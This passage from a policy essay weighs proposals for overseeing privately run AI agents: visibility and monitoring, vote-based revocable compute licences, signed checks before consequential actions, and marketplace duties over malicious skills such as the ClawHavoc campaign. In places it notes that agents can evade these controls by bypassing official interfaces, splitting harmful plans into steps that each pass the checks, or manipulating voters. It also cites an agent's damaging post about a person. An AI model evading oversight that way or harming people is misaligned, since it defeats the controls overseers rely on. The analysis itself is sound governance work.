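*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) described much of this problem before OpenClaw existed. It examined three ways to learn who is using agents and for what: identifiers attached to an agent's actions, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. A company that runs agents for its customers can do all of this itself. For agents that people run on their own, the paper suggested that hosts could ask customers with large deployments to prove they had such measures, and that websites and other services could refuse agents without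 them.

The part of the proposal that applies to hosts would not cover someone running just one private agent, because Chan and colleagues designed it for deployments that use noticeable amounts of computing power and could affect many people. No large host appears to require such proof. The nearest equivalent is a safer installation, such as DigitalOcean's version of OpenClaw, but customers can choose a different one.

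Developers have made more progress on the part for websites, mainly through signed requests and Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. The 2024 paper also predicted the main weakness of this approach, which is that an agent can avoid the official interface and use a website as a person would. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, still described visibility into agents as limited.

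### A revocable licence for computing time

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people an agent affects should vote at regular intervals on whether it may keep running. Each person receives a budget of voting credits to spend for or against the agent. If support is high enough, the agent's hardware receives a signed licence for a limited amount of computing. When the licence expires or the vote fails, the hardware stops running the agent. A separate safety limit caps the computing time however much support the agent has.

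The voting formula gives more weight to broad support than to large contributions. It adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the sum. In one example, five supporters spend 4 credits each, which gives (5 × 2)² = 100. One opponent spends 36 credits, which gives 36. The agent may run, although its supporters spent only 20 credits in total.

This is a sensible way to stop a rich opponent from shutting down a useful public service, but it is badly suited to harassment, where one person suffers most of the harm. A lone victim would need to spend 100 credits to cancel out the 20 that those five supporters spent together.

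Chandra and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a defined community, reversible effects and an impact that grows with computing power. They also leave open how to stop an agent from manipulating its voters. MJ Rathbun fails at least two of the conditions, because nobody could have listed the people it might affect and one damaging post took very little computing power. For most private agents, the API key already works as a revocable licence. Deciding when to revoke it is difficult, and a vote would be slow and easy to manipulate.

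### Checks at the point of action

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes letting an agent plan freely but preventing it from carrying out certain consequential actions by itself. The paper compares this to prescribing a controlled drug, which requires a valid licence and a check for dangerous interactions, regardless of the doctor's reasoning.

To release new software, for example, an agent would first declare its plan to a central service and receive a unique code. It would then collect signed statements from independent systems confirming that the software had passed its tests, that two people had approved it and that a security scan had found no serious flaws. Each statement would contain the code and an expiry time, so the agent couldn't reuse old ones. The central service would check the statements against fixed rules, allow or refuse the release, and record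 its decision in a log that nobody could secretly alter.

The gym's booking system needed a much simpler version of this, proof that the person cancelling a reservation had made it. Approval by a human maintainer served the same purpose at Matplotlib and DN42.

The method is weaker when no independent system can supply the relevant fact. For example, no database could have certified that MJ Rathbun's post was fair. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent could also break a harmful plan into steps that each pass the checks. The operator of a private agent decides whether to use the checks, unless the website or bank the agent deals with requires them.

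### Reporting malicious plugins

OpenClaw users can add abilities to their agents with packages called skills, many of which come from an online marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026 attackers uploaded malicious skills there, in a campaign that researchers named ClawHavoc. The skills' instructions persuaded users to run commands that stole passwords, API keys and cryptocurrency. Tews and Kolpakov count over 1,100 malicious skills, while Li reports 341 confirmed ones and over 9,000 compromised installations. Neither explains the difference, so the scale is uncertain.

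Tews and Kolpakov want marketplaces to follow rules like the US rules for reporting the side effects of medicines. A marketplace would have to disclose malicious packages, submit to audits and remove packages when an authority ordered it to. If it failed to act, it could be liable for the damage.

The proposal has a practical advantage over most others, because the marketplace has the harmful file and can examine it before anyone downloads it. Removing one skill could protect thousands of operators and the strangers whom criminals might attack with the stolen keys. But users can install skills from elsewhere, and automatic scanners miss some attacks. The rules also wouldn't have helped in the three main cases, since no account of those cases mentions a malicious skill.

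### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

These proposals give the work to different parties. One way to choose among them is to apply the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi's argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The Commission's guidelines similarly interpret each party's responsibilities partly according to who is best placed to prevent the harm. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers should block prohibited content because otherwise every agent developer would have to build the same safeguard.

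The DN42 bill is a good test case for accidental harm. Suppose one in 200 new cloud customers with an agent would accidentally run up a $6,500 bill, an expected loss of $32.50 per customer. If setting a spending limit takes $5 worth of a customer's time, every customer should set one, but careless customers won't. A cloud company could instead give all new accounts a low limit that customers can raise. If this costs each customer $1 in inconvenience, it is cheaper than having customers set their own limits, and it protects the careless ones.

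The same reasoning doesn't support every duty on the cloud company. Suppose its staff called each customer who placed an unusually large order, at $10 per call, and one such order in 5,000 was an accident. The company would spend $50,000 to prevent one $6,500 loss. These figures are invented, but the result depends only on most large orders being intentional, which seems likely.

Deliberate harm is different. A fraudster could avoid the harm at no cost, but the law already forbids fraud, and a fine does little to deter someone nobody can find. The duty to prevent the harm then has to fall on a company that can identify or stop the agent, and the cost of doing so depends on how much the company knows.

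Suppose a model provider's staff need five minutes to review a suspicious session and are paid $40 an hour. If the provider searches a million sessions without a complaint, and its detector wrongly flags 1.5% of them, staff will spend 1,250 hours reviewing innocent customers, which costs $50,000. A complaint that narrows the search to 10,000 sessions reduces this to 12.5 hours and $500. Spending $500 is reasonable to investigate a $5,000 fraud, but not a rude comment. These costs are a reason to prefer a duty to respond to good complaints over a duty to search for every harmful agent.

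Cost can't settle the whole question, though. It is hard to put a price on having a stranger read 150 private conversations. Sometimes the victim could avoid the harm most cheaply, for example by removing personal details from the internet, but few people would think it fair to hold Shambaugh responsible for the attack on him. And if companies paid for all the damage, operators would have less reason to be careful, which is a good argument for keeping operators liable even where a company also has a duty.

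### Objections to making intermediaries liable

Critics of liability for hosts and model providers fear that these companies would remove too much. A host earns $60 a year from a customer renting a $5-a-month server. If a complaint has even a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a $60,000 judgment, the expected cost equals that year's rent, so the host would do better to close the account without investigating. A law could reduce this incentive by punishing a company only for ignoring a well-documented complaint, and protecting one that investigated honestly but reached the wrong conclusion. The customer would also need a quick way to appeal.

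Surveillance is a more serious objection to proactive monitoring. Chan and colleagues warn that a few companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. As people use agents for more of their daily lives, records of the agents' activity also reveal more about the people. The researchers suggest giving investigators only the detail they need and requiring an independent decision before they can see a named user's records. These limits would protect privacy reasonably well if searches began with specific complaints, but poorly if governments could demand routine access.

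Liability could also favour large firms, which can more easily afford lawyers and abuse teams. If websites accepted agents only from certified companies, users might have to choose those companies even when their products were a poor fit. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who needs an agent that works in a less widely used language. They propose free, open-source identifiers, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit which gives websites free security certificates. Lighter duties for small hosts would also reduce large firms' advantage, but might attract the operators who most want to avoid oversight.

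Finally, operators can move to hosting companies in other countries. The EU AI Act is meant to limit this by covering foreign providers and deployers whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. This rule is easier to enforce against a large American laboratory with European customers than against an anonymous seller of servers. But an operator who uses a foreign host still has to reach the victim through a website, email service or bank, often one in the victim's own country. These companies usually can't identify the operator, but they can refuse the agent's next message or payment without waiting for the foreign host to reply.
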